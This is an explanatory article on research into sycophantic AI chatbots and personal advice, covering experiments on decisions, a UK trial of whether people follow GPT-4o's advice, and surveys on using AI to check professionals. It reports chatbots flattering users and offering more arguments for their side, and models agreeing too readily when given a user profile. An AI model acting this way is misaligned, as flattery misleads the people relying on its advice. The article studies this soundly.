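People seem to like agreement only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an AI about as sycophantic as a typical chatbot with one instructed to be more so. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. The two studies are consistent if people prefer mild approval to criticism but find excessive praise tiresome. That isn't especially encouraging for Gray Sky AI, whose users would have to prefer a chatbot that challenges them to one that mildly approves.

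### When AI advice pulls people the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann also included a group with no chat, which the *Science* study lacked. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a pool of thirty, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger or how likely an event was. Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed it with an AI.

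The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who leaned towards generosity and people who leaned towards meanness moved closer together in how much they gave, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted the opposite, that the AI would push people further in the direction they already favoured. On questions with a right answer, people who had talked to the AI were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile.

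Making the AI more sycophantic weakened its moderating effect but didn't reverse it, probably because a flattering answer can still contain information. An AI that praises someone's plan to put everything into shares may also mention that shares can halve in value, which some people don't know. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leanings more than others did, which is reassuring about daily users.

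But dividing an experimenter's money is very different from quarrelling with a sister. The participants had no past behaviour to defend, nobody had hurt them, and the tasks gave them all the facts, whereas people who describe their own quarrels choose which facts the AI gets. So sycophancy may do little harm to decisions about savings but more to decisions about whether to apologise. No study of real quarrels has yet included a comparison group that had no chat. Such a group would show how much of Cheng and colleagues' result comes from the AI's approval and how much from its disapproval.

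### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

The largest trial of personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two or three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice.

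The share of people who said they had followed advice from their chat was 16 points higher in the group that discussed personal problems than in the hobby group, where it was 59.5%. This gap is a better guide to how much more readily people act on advice about personal problems than the first group's share alone, because some of the advice was probably easy to take and some people may have said yes to please the researchers. People with more experience of chatbots were more likely to follow the advice, so daily users may be readier than most to act on it.

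Participants were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones, and at least 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. This could be dangerous if the advice were bad, but only 0.09% of the AI's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter caught those before anyone saw them. People also use some judgement about which advice to accept. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

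Following the advice didn't make people better off than a chat about hobbies would have. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on wellbeing than those who had discussed hobbies, which is not surprising after 20 minutes spent on a problem. By the second survey, the difference had gone. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who act on advice may be more willing to change something in their lives.

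A single conversation is a small intervention, and wellbeing is a crude measure of whether someone made the right decision. Someone who takes advice to leave a job may feel worse for three weeks but be glad of it for years. The trial also had no group who talked to a friend, a counsellor or nobody, so it can't show whether AI advice is better or worse than the alternatives. It does show that people act on the advice, so its quality matters.

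Half of the people who discussed a problem talked to a version of the AI that had information about them, such as their age and their answers to a questionnaire. Compared with people whose AI lacked this information, they were slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7% vs. 73.6%) and had slightly better wellbeing at the second survey. In the Meta study, a user profile made models agree too readily. So a chatbot that keeps information about its users may give them advice that suits their lives better, but it may also correct them less often.

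### Checking what the doctor said

People also use AI to check advice from other people. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* reports an August 2026 survey of 15,428 adults by Use.AI, an AI company with an interest in the subject. The survey found that 53% used AI to check what experts had told them before deciding whether to agree, and 64% were more confident about challenging professional advice after checking it with AI. Among those aged 18 to 34, 70% felt more comfortable asking challenging questions after consulting a chatbot, compared with 49% of people over 45.

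These figures don't fully support the headline. A patient who asks her doctor why she needs a drug may trust the doctor more after a good answer, and asking may also expose a mistake. But 46% of respondents in the same survey said that professional credentials carry less weight than they once did, which is closer to a loss of trust.

Whether the extra confidence is good depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the professional, which the survey didn't test. Even Use.AI's own chief executive, Ihor Herasymov, says that AI "has democratized confidence faster than it has democratised knowledge". The way people phrase their questions may also make the answers less reliable. Someone who tells a chatbot that their doctor wants to put them on statins, but that they don't think they need them, has also told it which answer they would like. The Oxford Internet Institute describes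 a study in which models that had done well on standard tests did much worse when helping real people. Users often didn't know what information to provide and struggled to tell good advice from bad.

### The case for asking an AI

Much of the criticism compares a chatbot with a wise friend or a good counsellor, and many people have neither. Anthropic reports that some people told Claude they were asking it because they couldn't find or afford a professional. For someone with an immigration problem and no money for a lawyer, mediocre advice may be better than none. Only 22% of people seeking guidance from Claude mentioned having turned to anyone or anything else, though others may have done so without saying so. Demand for this kind of help also seems to be growing in Britain, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from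 AI*, which describes a December 2025 survey of 2,000 people.

Even people with plenty of friends may prefer not to ask them for advice, because a friend may repeat what she hears or know the husband being discussed. Cheng and colleagues note that people already disclose more to AI than to other people. A conversation with a chatbot is private from people one knows, but the company that runs the chatbot may keep a copy. Anthropic, for example, could count requests for guidance only because it had the conversations, though it used an automated tool designed to protect people's privacy.

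A chatbot can also help people talk to each other. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, people described using ChatGPT to draft messages they found too hard to write and to decide what to raise with their therapist. One had dyslexia and ADHD and usually struggled to put their thoughts into words with confidence. Gray Sky AI would presumably count these people among the 73%, though it is hard to see what they lost.

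*From Content to Strategy* (2026) describes interviews with people who used AI to help with their relationships. About half saw little or no effect, and the other half thought it had helped, in some cases because it explained how the other person might see a conflict. Those who found AI helpful tended to use it less over time, while most of those who saw little effect wanted to keep using it. The people it helped may have learned something about their partners or friends and no longer needed to ask. There were few interviews, and they relied on people's own accounts, but the results don't fit the idea that helpful AI always makes people dependent.

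Rainie and Anderson report that some users in the Elon survey thought AI had given them better advice than their family or friends might have. Even if they are right, they may lose something by not asking the people they know. A friend who hears about a quarrel may call the next week to ask how it went. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely.

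Trials provide modest evidence of benefit. AI made people somewhat more accurate in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but in the British trial it left them no better off than a chat about hobbies did. Neither trial looked separately at people with nobody else to ask, who probably have the most to gain. These people also have nobody to tell them that the chatbot has only their side of the story, but they could ask it to describe the quarrel as the sister would.
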